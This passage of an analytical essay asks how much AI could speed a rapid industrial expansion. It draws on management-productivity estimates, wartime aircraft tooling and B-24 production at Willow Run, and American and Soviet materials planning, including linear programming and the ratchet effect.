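These effects are all far smaller than the threefold gain from better-run organisations that Davidson and Hadshar use in their tenfold estimate, and much closer to Binder's figure of about one-sixth. The two figures differ partly because they measure different things.

Productivity can mean output per worker or output per unit of all inputs. Suppose two pump factories each have 100 workers. One has 50 machines and makes 1,000 pumps a week, while the other has 100 machines and makes 1,500. Output per worker is 50% higher in the second factory, but if machines get a weight of one-third in the standard formula, doubling them should by itself raise output by about 26%. The second factory therefore gets only about 19% more output from the same inputs. Giving the first factory the second one's managers should raise its output by at most about 19%, unless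 it also gets more machines.

Binder's figure measures output per unit of input, but the main text of *The Industrial Explosion* says only that top firms are about three times as "productive" as the mean. If that means output per worker, part of the threefold difference comes from equipment. Davidson and Hadshar allow two standard deviations for better management, which corrects for this only roughly.

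We can apply their two standard deviations to Binder's data. He uses figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, in which the logarithms of productivity at the 90th and 10th percentiles of plants differ by about 0.8. The plant at the 90th percentile therefore gets about 2.2 times as much from its inputs as the one at the 10th. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the two plants are 2.56 standard deviations apart, so one standard deviation is about 0.31. An improvement of two standard deviations is then

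e^(2 × 0.31) ≈ 1.9

This is a large gain, within the range of 1.7 to 3.7 that Davidson and Hadshar take from the literature. A threefold gain would require the plant at the 90th percentile to be about four times as productive as the one at the 10th. *How management practices drive firms' performance in the long run* reports a ratio of about two for a typical American industry and more than four for India and China. So a threefold gain might be a reasonable upper limit for countries where productivity differs that much between firms, but it looks too high for the United States.

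Even 1.9 would require AI to close the whole difference. Binder more cautiously assumes that AI could close only a third of it, based on a 2019 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. The study found that management practices, research, spending on information technology and workers' education together explained about a third of the spread between plants, and Binder thinks AI could substitute for all four. His appendix puts the gap between the average plant and the 90th percentile at 0.35 in logarithms. Closing a third of that gap would give a gain of about one-eighth, slightly less than his figure of one-sixth.

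These differences have a large effect on the forecast. Davidson and Hadshar's three factors multiply to 12, but replacing their factor of 3 with 1.9 lowers the product to 7.6, and using Binder's gain of one-sixth lowers it to 4.7. Most of the remaining increase would then come from the other two factors, more productive workers and more of them.

The experiments suggest that Binder is about right for the first year or two of a ramp but too pessimistic about the longer run, since trained firms in America and Italy eventually gained more than a sixth. Davidson and Hadshar could reply that ten hours of classes or a trip to America gives a firm much less help than an excellent manager watching every machine all day. They could add that AI might find methods no existing firm uses, in which case today's best plants would not be the limit. Both replies are fair grounds for thinking the gain could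 be larger than anything measured so far, but neither supports the specific figure of three.

### Which parts of a manager's job AI could do

AI could most obviously help at once by diagnosing a plant's problems. The Indian owners mostly did not know what they were doing wrong, and an AI system with access to records of a plant's stock and breakdowns could tell them cheaply. Giorcelli suggests that the Italian firms left out of the programme may not have heard about the new practices, or may not have known how to introduce them without help from American experts. Advice that any firm could get for a few dollars would help with both problems.

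AI could also do much of what the Job Methods course taught, such as planning production and tracking orders by delivery date. Firms that took this course held less unused stock afterwards. Much of the Job Instructions course consisted of standard procedures and routine maintenance, which an AI could write down and check.

Job Relations is the harder case, and it had the largest effects of the three courses on every outcome Bianchi and Giorcelli measured. Firms that took it had fewer strikes, spent more on training and performance bonuses, and defined people's responsibilities more clearly. An AI could draft a bonus scheme in a minute, but the scheme works only if workers believe the firm will pay. A worker with a grievance needs someone with the authority to settle it. Supervisors also have to earn the trust of people who see them every day. Workers might come to trust an AI supervisor too,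 perhaps because it treated everyone by the same rules, but none of these studies tested that.

Good advice also needs support from top management. The people running Training Within Industry soon concluded that success depended on this support, so they trained only firms that wanted to take part. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2020) found that, nine years after the experiment in India, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, although the treated plants were still clearly ahead of the others. Among the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that a manager had left or that the directors had no time. AI could help when a manager leaves, because it would still have the records and could explain the practice to the new manager. It could make up for the directors' lack of time only if they were willing to let it decide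 some things without them.

Even so, AI could raise the Penrose limit by doing only part of a manager's job. Suppose managers still had to spend 30% of their time settling disputes, negotiating and being present on the factory floor, but AI could do the rest of their work. Suppose also that each new manager still needed half a year of an experienced manager's time. The earlier formula then gives maximum growth of (1 − 0.3)/0.5, or 140% a year, which is faster than the aircraft workforce grew during the war. These percentages are guesses, but they suggest that AI could stop managers from being the binding constraint well before it could do all of their work.

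## Drawings, tooling and process planning

To start mass production, even a well-managed factory needs production drawings, a plan for making each part, and tooling, as well as a design. Tooling means the jigs, fixtures, dies and gauges for one product. A jig guides a drill or holds parts in position while workers join them, a fixture holds a part still in a machine, a die presses sheet metal into shape, and a gauge checks the finished part's size. For example, a factory has to complete six steps before it can make an aluminium rib for an aircraft wing by the thousand.

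| Step | What it involves for the rib | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Production drawing | Give every dimension and how far it may vary | Thinking |
| Process plan | Choose the machines and the order of pressing, heating and drilling | Thinking |
| Tool design | Design the die that presses the rib and the jig that guides the drill | Thinking |
| Toolmaking | Cut and assemble the die and the jig | Cutting metal |
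| Tryout | Press some ribs, measure them and fit them to the neighbouring parts | Testing |
| Correction | Find the fault, change the drawing or the tool, and try again | All three |

AI might do the first three steps almost instantly. Toolmaking and tryout would still take time, although good engineers can design tools that are quicker to make. Correction sends the work back to an earlier step, so a wrong dimension can delay the work by weeks if nobody notices it until the toolmakers have cut the die.

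An aircraft design that is good enough to fly may be far from ready for a factory. In Mensforth's figures for ten types of British wartime aircraft, about a third of the total engineering hours came after the first flight, while engineers were completing the production drawings. On one night fighter, the total rose from 100,000 hours at the first flight to 311,000. Firms had hurried to get prototypes into the air and often worked from sketchy drawings that skilled builders could interpret but a factory full of new workers could not.

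Mensforth estimates that 5,000 to 10,000 of each plane's parts needed their own tooling, with an average of at least two tools per part. One American bomber needed more than 13,000 press tools alone. By the time the first production plane of a new type flew, a British company had usually spent at least three times as much on making tools as on making planes.

### Ford and the B-24 bomber

Before 1939 an order for fifty planes was large. Skilled mechanics built each plane from the floor up and adjusted the parts until they fitted, and foremen remembered much of the information missing from the drawings. In late 1940 the Air Corps chose Ford to help make the B-24, a four-engine bomber that Consolidated Aircraft had designed. Ford planned to supply other companies with 100 sets of parts a month from a new plant at Willow Run in Michigan. During 1941 the government raised this to 150 sets and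 200 complete planes.

The drawings Ford's engineers collected covered only about 80% of the plane and often contradicted each other. Ford redrew everything, turning 7,500 drawings into more than 20,000 that people with no experience of aircraft could follow. It also divided the plane into 11 major assemblies and 69 subassemblies, according to The Henry Ford's museum catalogue entry *Ford Motor Company Manual Containing Material Control Flow Chart*. This division let many teams work at once.

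Ford relied much more on dies than other aircraft makers did. *B-24 Liberator assembly Line Fort Worth Texas*, a page on the hobby site World War Photos, describes how Ford's presses punched parts out of sheet metal and pierced the rivet holes at the same time, where other companies used saws, routers and drills. Using dies saves a lot of labour on every plane but requires far more tooling before the first one is built.

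Ford also had to learn how aircraft differ from cars. General Aviation News' *Production miracles built the American air armada in World War II* (2020) recounts that Consolidated's engineers had to tell Ford not to make holes in aluminium parts oversized or elongated. Car makers did this with fenders so that workers could adjust the fenders by hand. An AI system given the aircraft industry's manuals could probably have flagged this at the start.

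Ford's Willow Run plant produced almost nothing in its first two years, and at one point the government considered taking it over. But a comparison of the five plants that built the B-24 gives a more favorable picture of Ford than its reputation does.

| Plant | Months to the fifth B-24 | Months to the thousandth | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 19 | 29 | 10 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 23 | 35 | 12 |
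| North American, Dallas | 18 | 34 | 16 |
| Consolidated, Fort Worth | 18 | 36 | 18 |
| Douglas, Tulsa | 23 | 43 | 20 |

Ford was among the slowest to start, but then increased production faster than any plant except San Diego, where Consolidated had designed the plane. By April 1944 it was finishing a bomber every 63 minutes. Kassel Mission's *B-24 Liberator Production Pool 1940-1945* credits it with 6,792 complete planes and 1,893 sets of parts. The long preparation probably helped Ford speed up later, although by then the Army needed the larger B-29 more.

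It is hard to say how much of the 23 months went into redrawing, because Ford was also building an enormous factory, making dies and hiring thousands of people. North American reportedly found the new drawings unacceptable for its Dallas plant and drew its own. If every factory needs drawings that suit its own machines and workers, abundant AI engineering would be useful each time another company joined the programme, not only at the beginning.

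Mensforth reports that a British firm building another company's aircraft design had to start production at least five or six months after the original firm. This was probably so that the second firm could use drawings and methods that the first had already corrected. AI could pass on each correction within minutes, but somebody would still have to find the fault by making the part.

### Shortages of engineers and toolmakers

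The fullest contemporary study of these delays, *Problems of accelerating aircraft production during World War II* (Lilley et al., 1946), called the time that aircraft companies needed to expand their management and turn it into working teams "one of the principal factors limiting the speed of the wartime expansion". This statement is about managers, so it is better evidence for the Penrose effect than for a shortage of designers. But *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, which quotes it, also describes an acute shortage of engineers. Demand for them was so high that some left established firms and made huge profits by setting up their own.

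The same history uses Lilley's dates for when important planes reached each stage. The intervals below, in months, are calculated from those dates.

| Plane | Start of design to first flight | First flight to first production plane | First production plane to 500th |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-24 heavy bomber | 15 | 18 | 12 |
| P-47 fighter | 10 | 7 | 12 |
| B-29 heavy bomber | 27 | 10 | 12 |
| A-26 light bomber | 18 | 14 | 14 |

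The last interval hardly varies, even between a fighter and the largest bomber of the war. The time taken to design the plane and prepare the factory varied much more, which suggests that these stages had more room for improvement. Excluding the much-delayed B-17, planes whose design began before 1939 took about four and a quarter years to reach the 500th plane, and later ones took about three. The official historians attribute the 15-month saving to many factors, chiefly the change from a peacetime pace to an emergency. So some of the earlier delay came from a lack of urgency, which AI engineers would not have fixed.

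Mensforth gives stronger evidence that engineers were the limit in Britain. He had no doubt that design staffs were too small and that larger ones would have shortened development substantially. He also found that suppliers could increase the output of a raw material in less time than it took to redesign a plane for a different material and test the changes.

But Mensforth thought that about 25% more staff would be enough. Typical British firms had 100 to 130 draughtsmen, while American engineering staffs grew to between 1,000 and 3,000 people, and he feared that teams of that size turned their best engineers into administrators. AI might avoid this problem. Still, his estimate implies that adding engineers would have stopped helping quite early. The shortage returned in the early 1950s, when the AIA, an industry association, again expected more trouble from a lack of engineers and skilled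 technicians than of ordinary workers.

Toolmakers were scarce too, and their work depended on the engineers' drawings. Sohler's *Operating Control Techniques* (January 1946) describes the problem at North American Aviation, where tooling departments were already working 50 to 60 hours a week and could not hire more people. If they started each tool just in time, too much of the work fell in the last one or two months before the first plane. Planners therefore spread the work over the earlier months, but they could do this only if the engineers released enough drawings. If the engineers could not, the company postponed the plane or used less permanent tooling.

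Suppose the tools for a plane take 200,000 hours of work and the toolmakers can provide 10,000 hours a week. If all the drawings are ready on the first day, the job takes 20 weeks. If only a quarter are ready and the rest arrive after ten weeks, the toolmakers work for five weeks, wait for five and then need another 15. Instant drawings would cut the job from 25 weeks to 20. Any further saving would require more toolmakers, faster machines or fewer tools.

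Better planning sometimes reduced the number of tools a factory needed. In 1944 North American stopped building B-25 bombers at its California plant to build more P-51 fighters there. Planners calculated how many extra jigs they would need, then allowed for workers becoming faster with practice. Surprisingly often, this showed that the company could do without the extra jig.

The conversion shows how quickly a factory can change when most of the preparation is complete. The planners first allowed three weeks for the assembly area, then cut this to ten days by making conveyor parts in advance and rebuilding each station as soon as the last B-25 had passed it. On the first Monday after the move, the new line completed 14 fighters. Sohler was describing his own industry's success, but his figures are specific and the method is plausible.

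Converting a factory to a plane it had never built took an average of 28 months, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. That was only three months less than the average for a new plant, even though the building and many of the workers were already there. The comparison is inexact because the 28 months run until full production and overlap with the last months of production of the old plane, but it still suggests that drawings, tooling and learning to make the plane caused much more of the delay than rearranging the factory.

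### Design changes during production

Engineers kept working on a plane long after production began. North American spent about two million engineering hours on the B-25 over five years, roughly four times Mensforth's figure for designing the largest British bombers. Chrysler had to make more than 6,000 changes to one aircraft engine, which led to nearly 50,000 change orders. Flight tests of the B-29 produced 900 changes before large-scale production started.

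These changes were especially awkward for Ford because its methods depended on a fixed design, as The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant* explains. Each modification meant slow, expensive work on the assembly line. A factory that has invested more in dies for one shape loses more when the shape changes. Part of the more than $600 million that the government spent on aircraft plants in 1943 and 1944 paid for new tooling for later models.

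The modification centres let the factories put off some of this disruption. The first opened in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in January 1942. The aircraft companies were too busy to run them all, so the Army Air Forces turned to airlines, which had maintenance shops. There were eventually 28 centres.

The centres employed just over 45,000 people at their peak, equal to about 2% of the aircraft industry's workforce at the end of 1943. Including all 28,000 men at two large depots in Europe, which also spent most of their effort on modifications, raises the figure to only about 3.5%. Some accounts claim that the centres used 25% to 50% of all the labour that went into military aircraft, which is probably far too high.

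The time spent modifying each plane also suggests a lower share. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* gives a range of a dozen to many hundreds of hours, while a B-24 airframe took 14,500 hours to build at San Diego in January 1944. The higher percentages may come from the Air Service Command's repair shops, where modifications made up 40% to 50% of the work in late 1943. They may also reflect extreme cases, such as a plane that took 9,000 hours to build and another 8,000 to modify.

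Better engineering could have prevented some of these changes. Engineers could have found missing tolerances and contradictions between drawings without combat experience. Engineers today could probably find some of the B-29's faults by simulation before the first flight, but not all, because a simulation includes only effects its makers know how to model.

In other cases people knew what to change but the factory had not yet done it. The centres installed standard equipment that the American and British services had agreed on but the assembly lines were not yet fitting. The British had also found by 1941 that American planes needed many alterations for combat, and General George Brett recommended making as many as possible before shipping the planes. AI could have passed on such lessons sooner, but the factories would still have needed time to alter their tools.

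The remaining changes depended on events that engineers could not have predicted in detail. Commanders sent B-24s to hunt submarines, which the designers had not expected. Target-finding equipment changed very quickly. Engineers know how to protect a plane against sand or extreme cold, but they don't know in advance which planes will go to the desert. In 1943 the Army Air Forces tried to simplify modifications by using one standard set for Europe and another for the war against Japan. This did not work well because needs still varied from one area to another.

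Freezing aircraft designs would have made production easier, but the planes would have been worse. The official historians think that mass-producing the 1940 models unchanged might have been disastrous. Mensforth argues that if Britain had concentrated on a few existing designs, it would never have had the Lancaster, a successful heavy bomber developed from the earlier Manchester.

### AI in design, machining and tooling

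AI has its strongest measured results in the early steps, which produce files, but mistakes in those files are expensive. The AI agents that Dong and colleagues tested often got dimensions wrong, as wartime draughtsmen did. If 1% of Ford's 20,000 new drawings had contained such an error, 200 would have been wrong. With two tools for each part, toolmakers might have had to alter or remake 400 tools.

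An AI system might be more useful at first for checking drawings than for making them. It could compare the drawings of two parts that join and report any holes that do not line up, or list every dimension without a tolerance. Ford's engineers had to find problems like these by hand. An engineer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but may not discover a missed error until tryout.

Process plans and machining programs are harder to judge on a computer. The procedures in *Mechanical Engineering Skills* help an agent write a process plan, but the plan is good only if the factory's machines can carry it out. The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues does not test this. A computer-controlled machine tool follows its program exactly, so a wrong number in the program produces a wrong cut. AI could write and check the program faster, but cutting a steel die would take just as long unless the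 AI also found a faster way to cut it.

Tooling also has to allow for how materials behave. Some manufacturers tried making full-size rivet holes in both parts before joining them. Mensforth reports that this mostly failed, because the sheets varied and the metal crept during riveting. Factories instead made the holes in one part and drilled through them into the other. An AI system could have recommended this method if it had known about the problem, but in a new process somebody has to discover the problem first.

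Public plans for AI engineering are often more ambitious than these results. Shephard's *US Navy weighs “Super Intelligence” role in designing a quieter SSN(X)* reports that the US Navy is asking companies how "Super Intelligence" could help it design a new attack submarine, which it expects to start buying in 2040. The request shows that a major customer is interested, but it is not evidence that AI can shorten the design work or produce the tooling.

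Cheap engineering could also allow some of the preparation to be done before an emergency. From 1927 the US War Department asked for "educational orders", small contracts that would let companies practise making unfamiliar weapons and work out the tooling. Congress did not authorise them until 1938, and most of the Air Corps' share of the money came only in 1941. The military had also surveyed about 20,000 factories, but the detailed production studies tended to be out of date by the time they were finished. AI could keep drawings and process plans for thousands of factories up to date at little cost, but workers would still need to make the product, as in an educational order, to find out what goes wrong.

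### How much time perfect engineering would save

Ford's B-24 production at Willow Run allows a rough estimate of how much time AI might save. Ford took 23 months to reach its fifth plane and another 12 to reach its thousandth. Nobody recorded how much of this time Ford spent waiting for engineers, so the breakdown below is a guess. It counts only work on the critical path, and assumes that AI produces every drawing, process plan and tool design instantly and without any error that existing knowledge could prevent.

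| Stage | Assumed months | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawing the plane, planning the processes and designing the tools | 7 | 7 |
| Making dies, jigs and special machines | 10 | 0 |
| Tryout and correction up to the fifth plane | 6 | 3 |
| Fifth plane to thousandth | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 35 | 13 |

The estimate is based on two assumed shares of the delay. Bad drawings and tool designs are assumed to have caused half of the delay in tryout, and avoidable faults and slow redesign a quarter of the delay after the fifth plane, with the rest coming from training, shortages and unforeseeable changes. Perfect engineering would then remove 37% of the lead time, and by the earlier speed-up formula the ramp would be about 1.6 times as fast. If the savings were half as large, they would be 19% of the lead time and the ramp would be 1.2 times as fast. If they were 50% larger, the figures would be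 56% and 2.3.

San Diego offers a partial check. Its engineers had designed the B-24, so they did not have to learn it from another company's drawings, and the plant reached its thousandth plane six months sooner than Ford. Better engineering information cannot explain the whole difference, because San Diego also had an existing factory and workforce. However, San Diego had its own engineering delays, which perfect AI engineers would have removed.

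The share would be higher for a new product, which would have to be designed first. It would also be higher if AI shortened the ten months of toolmaking, which the table leaves unchanged. Engineers could choose simpler temporary tools for the first planes, as North American sometimes did, and replace them with dies once production was under way. The factory would start sooner but need more labour for each early plane, and the toolmakers would have to make some tools twice.

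## Allocating materials in wartime America and the Soviet Union

A factory with good drawings and finished tools still needs metal, and during a rapid expansion many other factories need the same metal. Deciding who should get it is difficult because industries use one another's products. Building more bombers requires more aluminium, which requires more electricity, which may require more copper. In peacetime, market economies allocate most materials through prices. During the Second World War, American officials allocated a few scarce materials themselves, while Soviet planners tried to allocate nearly everything, in peace as well as in war.

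Even a small change of plan could have large effects elsewhere. In March 1940 the US War Department proposed adding 800 first-line combat planes to the Air Corps. According to *Production Planning and Organization*, another chapter of the official Air Forces history, the staff calculated that this would also require 1,792 more training planes to train the crews and another 394 combat planes for reserves and replacements. With a few other types, the total came to more than 3,000. The staff had just finished when President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes, and they had to start again.

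### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy makes only steel and machinery, and each industry uses some of both. The planner wants 100 units of steel and 50 of machinery left over for final use, such as building ships.

| | Needed per unit of steel made | Needed per unit of machinery made | Wanted for final use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 0.2 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Machinery | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 |

If *S* is the total output of steel and *M* the total output of machinery, then

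*S* = 0.2*S* + 0.3*M* + 100

*M* = 0.4*S* + 0.1*M* + 50

The solution is 175 units of steel and about 133 of machinery. Of the steel, 35 units go back into making steel and 40 go into making machinery, which leaves the 100 the planner wanted.

Now suppose the steelmakers claim that they need 0.3 units of steel for each unit they make, when they really need 0.2. The same equations then give 206 units of steel and 147 of machinery. These totals are wrong even though the arithmetic is exact, so a faster computer would only produce them sooner. If the economy can produce that much, the steelmakers end up with about 21 units of steel that they don't need. If it can make only 175 units of steel, the planner will think the original plan is impossible and unnecessarily cut deliveries of both products by 15%.

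### From priority ratings to rationed metal

The American government first tried to allocate materials with priority ratings, which determined whose order a supplier filled first. This works only while few orders have the top rating. If a valve maker can produce 100 valves a month but its top-rated orders add up to 150, it can't use the ratings to choose among them. Officials responded by adding higher ratings, but soon too many orders had those as well. By the winter of 1942–43, a manufacturer with too many AA-1 orders had to fill them by date of receipt, so the Navy could get electrical equipment for ships a year from launch while the Army waited for something it needed urgently.

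Ratings inflated partly because the armed services had ordered more than the country could make. *Full Tide of War*, part of an official account of American wartime administration, reports that in January 1942 the War Production Board added up the services' programmes for the year and got about $60 billion. The Board's experts thought about $40 billion was feasible. Output eventually beat their estimate by 10% but was still far below what the services wanted. In the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had not arrived.

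The board's next system was the Production Requirements Plan, which became compulsory for about 10,000 of the larger war contractors in October 1942. Each plant reported everything it needed, and the board added up the reports and allotted materials to each plant directly. This was much like the two-industry calculation, but with thousands of plants and only clerks to process the forms. Time magazine wrote that the plan strangled itself "in its own red tape". Some large manufacturers called it unworkable, as did the Army, which wanted to control the metal itself. The board announced a replacement only a month after making the plan compulsory, although the reports revealed large excess stocks and helped production in many places. The plan might have worked much better with AI to read the forms and query the odd ones.

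The replacement was the Controlled Materials Plan, which Ferdinand Eberstadt, a vice chairman of the board, presented in November 1942. It began partly in April 1943 and fully in July. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, on the theory that whoever controlled these metals could steer most of the economy. Each quarter the plan worked as follows:

1. The Army, the Navy and the other agencies that ordered goods, fourteen in all according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1943), worked out how much of each metal their programmes needed.
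2. A committee of the War Production Board compared these requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a fixed amount.
3. Each agency divided its amount among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its share on to its suppliers along with its orders, and they did the same with theirs.

This probably worked better partly because it divided up the calculation. The board had to set about a dozen totals for each metal instead of judging thousands of plants, and the agencies and contractors who knew the weapons worked out the rest. Another likely reason is that each agency had to choose between its own projects. An officer could give a high rating to one more order while giving up almost nothing, but an agency that gave more steel to tanks had less for trucks. Agencies could still exaggerate their total needs, so the board's staff checked the requests.

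Even honest agencies found their needs hard to estimate. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution*, from January 1943, considers several ways the Navy could do this, such as asking steel companies what was on their books or asking shipbuilders what they would use, and finds serious limitations in each.

The Controlled Materials Plan probably gets some credit that belongs to cuts in supply programmes. The Army had cut its supply programme for 1942 from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, months before the new plan took effect. Metal supplies were also growing. But officials thought well enough of the plan to bring it back during the Korean War, again to replace priority ratings, as Time reported.

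Rationing metal did not solve the shortage of components such as valves, motors and bearings. A shipyard could have all its steel and still wait for pumps. The board was already scheduling the production and distribution of some scarce components, such as compressors and jewel bearings, before the winter of 1942–43, and it extended this control to others in February 1943. For ships, tanks and a few other programmes, it also asked every firm in the supply chain to tell its suppliers which finished product each part was for and when it was needed. By February 1944 officials had simplified this system because the paperwork took too long. Software could have done most of the paperwork if the firms had sent it accurate data.

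### Soviet material balances

The Soviet state planning committee, Gosplan, used a method called material balances. For each important material, it drew up a sheet that listed expected sources on one side, such as production, stocks and imports, and uses on the other, including other industries, construction and exports.

The political leadership first set output targets. Ministries passed these to their plants, and the plants sent back requests for the inputs they would need. Gosplan then compared the two sides of each sheet. If users wanted more steel than the mills were due to produce, Gosplan could raise the steel target, but the mills would then need more coal and machinery, which changed other sheets. Making more machinery would also require more steel.

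The two-industry example shows how long these revisions take to settle. Suppose the planners start with the 100 units of steel and 50 of machinery wanted for final use, then keep adding the inputs each increase requires.

| Revisions | Steel | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 |
| One | 135 | 95 |
| Two | 156 | 114 |
| Four | 170 | 128 |
| Complete | 175 | 133 |

Planners who stopped after one revision would leave the economy 23% short of steel. They calculated hundreds of balances by hand, so they could not make many revisions before the year began. They often closed the gap by telling plants to use less steel per machine, or by cutting deliveries to less important users. They also had to plan in broad categories. The first Soviet input-output model, from 1960, distinguished only 157 products, so a plan could balance for steel as a whole while a plant received the wrong size of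 pipe.

Gathering the data was slow too. In *Optimizing things in the USSR*, a blog post about Soviet planning, Said (2016) relays a researcher's complaint, from a 1973 book on the subject, that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and only 10% on modelling. AI could do much of that cleaning today, though it could not restore facts that nobody had recorded.

### Kantorovich's method

A balanced plan can still be a poor one. In 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich was helping the plywood industry plan its production, according to an essay on economic calculation by C4SS, an anarchist think tank. He found a general method for getting the most from limited resources, now called linear programming.

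A made-up plywood factory shows the idea. It has two machines and needs equal numbers of birch and pine sheets.

| | Birch sheets per hour | Pine sheets per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 6 | 5 |
| Machine B | 5 | 1 |

If each machine splits its time to make equal numbers of both, the factory gets about 3.6 pairs an hour. If machine A makes only pine and machine B only birch, it gets 5 pairs, or 40% more. Machine A is better at both jobs, but it should leave the birch to machine B, which is very poor at pine. A foreman might see this at once with two machines, but probably not with fifty machines and twenty kinds of wood.

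In general, a linear program looks for a list of outputs *y* that solves

maximise *v* · *y*, subject to *Cy* ≤ *x*

Here *v* is the value of one unit of each product, *C* is the amount of each resource that a unit uses, and *x* is the amount of each resource available. The solution also includes a shadow price for each resource, which is the extra value the plan could produce with one more unit of it. A manager could use these prices to judge whether saving an hour on machine A was worth using more glue.

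The method needs all three lists of numbers. Kantorovich avoided part of the difficulty with *v* by fixing the proportions of the products in advance, as in the plywood example, but somebody still has to choose those proportions. Choosing them is easier in wartime, when commanders can say roughly how many bombers and escort ships they want, than when planners have to value every kind of shoe.

### Whether computers were too slow

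By the 1960s some economists thought computers would solve the planning problem. Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, suggested in 1967 that the market was a kind of pre-electronic computing device. Whether computers could solve the planning problem depends on which calculation a planner needs.

The computer scientist Cockshott, in *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning*, presents an algorithm that balances a plan in a number of steps roughly proportional to *N* log *N*, where *N* is the complexity of the economy. It is fast because most products need few direct inputs. A bicycle needs steel tubes and rubber tyres, but not ten million other things. Suppose there are 10 million products with 100 direct inputs each, and the computer makes 20 revisions. It has to do

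10,000,000 × 100 × 20 = 20 billion multiplications

which takes an ordinary modern computer seconds or minutes. Cockshott and his co-author Allin Cottrell concluded that planning a large economy would need only about as much computing as weather forecasting, a suggestion that P2P Foundation's *Labour Algorithms* considers at least plausible.

*In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, by the statistician Shalizi (2012), is much more pessimistic because it is about the harder problem of finding the best plan. Under the best guarantee he knew of for linear programming, the number of steps grows like *n*^3.5, where *n* is the number of quantities to choose. A problem a thousand times as large can therefore take about 30 billion times as long. The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, and a good desktop program in 2012 could handle that many variables in a few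 minutes. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to somebody in Moscow, so the planner needs a separate variable for each product in each place.

Shalizi generously assumed that a desktop could solve the 12-million-variable problem in one second. The last column below is for a computer 10 million times as fast as that desktop, which is roughly how the largest supercomputers of the 2020s compare with a desktop from 2012.

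| Variables | 2012 desktop | 10 million times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 12 million products | 1 second | Almost no time |
| The same in 1,000 places | 1,000 years | About an hour |
| The same in 1 million places | About 30 trillion years | About 3 million years |

The one-hour estimate is optimistic. It becomes about six days if the starting figure is three minutes instead of one second, and a supercomputer reaches full speed only if the problem can be split into parts and solved in parallel. Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, doubts that economic problems split up so neatly. But *n*^3.5 is a worst-case bound, and practical methods have improved enormously. The optimisation expert Martin Grötschel observed that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003.

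In his reply, Shalizi accepts that Cockshott's kind of calculation is possible but says it solves the wrong problem, because it assumes that planners have already chosen what to make and settled on one way to make each thing. In the plywood factory, it would add up the machine hours for a given plan but would not show that the machines should swap jobs. This criticism seems right, but adding up is still useful in a ramp, when commanders have often fixed the targets and urgently need to know whether there is enough metal to meet them.

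A rapid industrial expansion is also much smaller than a national economy. A plan covering 100 materials and components for each of 10,000 plants in each of 12 months has 12 million variables, about as many as a desktop computer could handle in 2012. Deciding whether to build a plant is harder, because half a steel mill is useless and linear programming assumes that quantities can vary smoothly. Even so, computing power probably would not limit wartime planning on the American scale today. It severely limited Soviet planners, and it might still limit anyone who tried to find the best plan for every product in every town.

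### Why plants hid what they could make

Linear programming also assumes that the planner has accurate numbers. But Shalizi thinks that people will lie to planners about their resources and capacities, and that mathematics offers no good way to deal with it. Friedrich Hayek raised a separate objection, that some of the necessary knowledge never reaches a planner.

Soviet managers had a strong reason to understate what their plants could make. They earned bonuses for meeting their targets, and planners tended to base the next target on the last result. Suppose a pump plant can make 120 pumps a month, its target is 100, and meeting the target adds 30% to the manager's basic pay. In one year out of four, late castings cut output by a tenth. If the manager reports the plant's true capacity, the target rises to 120 and he loses the bonus in every bad year, which costs him an average of 7.5% of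 his basic pay a year. If he makes about 102 pumps and hides the spare capacity, he can earn the bonus every year, since even in a bad year the plant could make 108. Economists call this the ratchet effect. A better planning program would not remove his incentive to hide capacity, and might make him more careful about what he reported.

Unreliable supplies also gave managers a reason to hoard. A manager who expects to receive only 80% of the steel he orders will ask for 125 tons when he needs 100. If most managers do this, planners stop believing the requests and cut them, so managers ask for even more. A plant that missed its target might also count unfinished pumps as finished. The false figure then went into the plans of every factory waiting for those pumps.

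The cost of hoarding did little to deter firms. The Hungarian economist János Kornai said that a firm has a "soft budget constraint" when it expects the state to cover its losses. Such a firm loses little by ordering an extra lathe and leaving it idle, whereas an ordinary company could go bankrupt if it did this too often.

Access to Soviet archives let researchers study this behaviour much more closely. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys the work on Stalin's period and describes new evidence on managers' reports, their incentives and the extent of corruption. It discusses a study by Lazarev and Gregory of every request for motor vehicles from Stalin's personal reserve in 1932 and 1933. According to the blog post *Keep on Truckin', Stalin-Style*, a Politburo commission under Vyacheslav Molotov made the final decisions, and the files contain letters of support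 as well as the arguments for each request. Getting a truck could therefore depend partly on finding an influential person to write a letter, which would not appear in a material balance.

American officers behaved similarly without Soviet bonuses or a Soviet political system. *Full Tide of War* describes supply officers who overstated how much steel a tank needed and set delivery dates far too early. Some tried to finish goods in 1942 that would have sat in storage for two years. In some shipyards, investigators found steel that the builders could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort ships to fight submarines. Most of these officers probably believed in what they were doing. Each was responsible for one programme, and nobody would blame him for a shortage in another.

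### Soviet priority programmes

The same Soviet system was sometimes very effective. In 1942, after losing much of its industrial territory, the Soviet Union made more tanks and aircraft than Germany, and in 1957 it launched the first satellite. Any explanation of why Soviet planning failed also has to account for these successes.

Priority seems to be a large part of why Soviet planning worked better for tanks than for the economy as a whole. If steel ran short, planners could protect the tank factories and let makers of furniture or farm tools go without. Tanks were also fairly easy to count and inspect, and the army had good reason to reject any that did not run. The leadership could follow a few such programmes closely enough to notice false reports, but it could not do this for 12 million products. American priority ratings had worked for the same reason while few orders had them.

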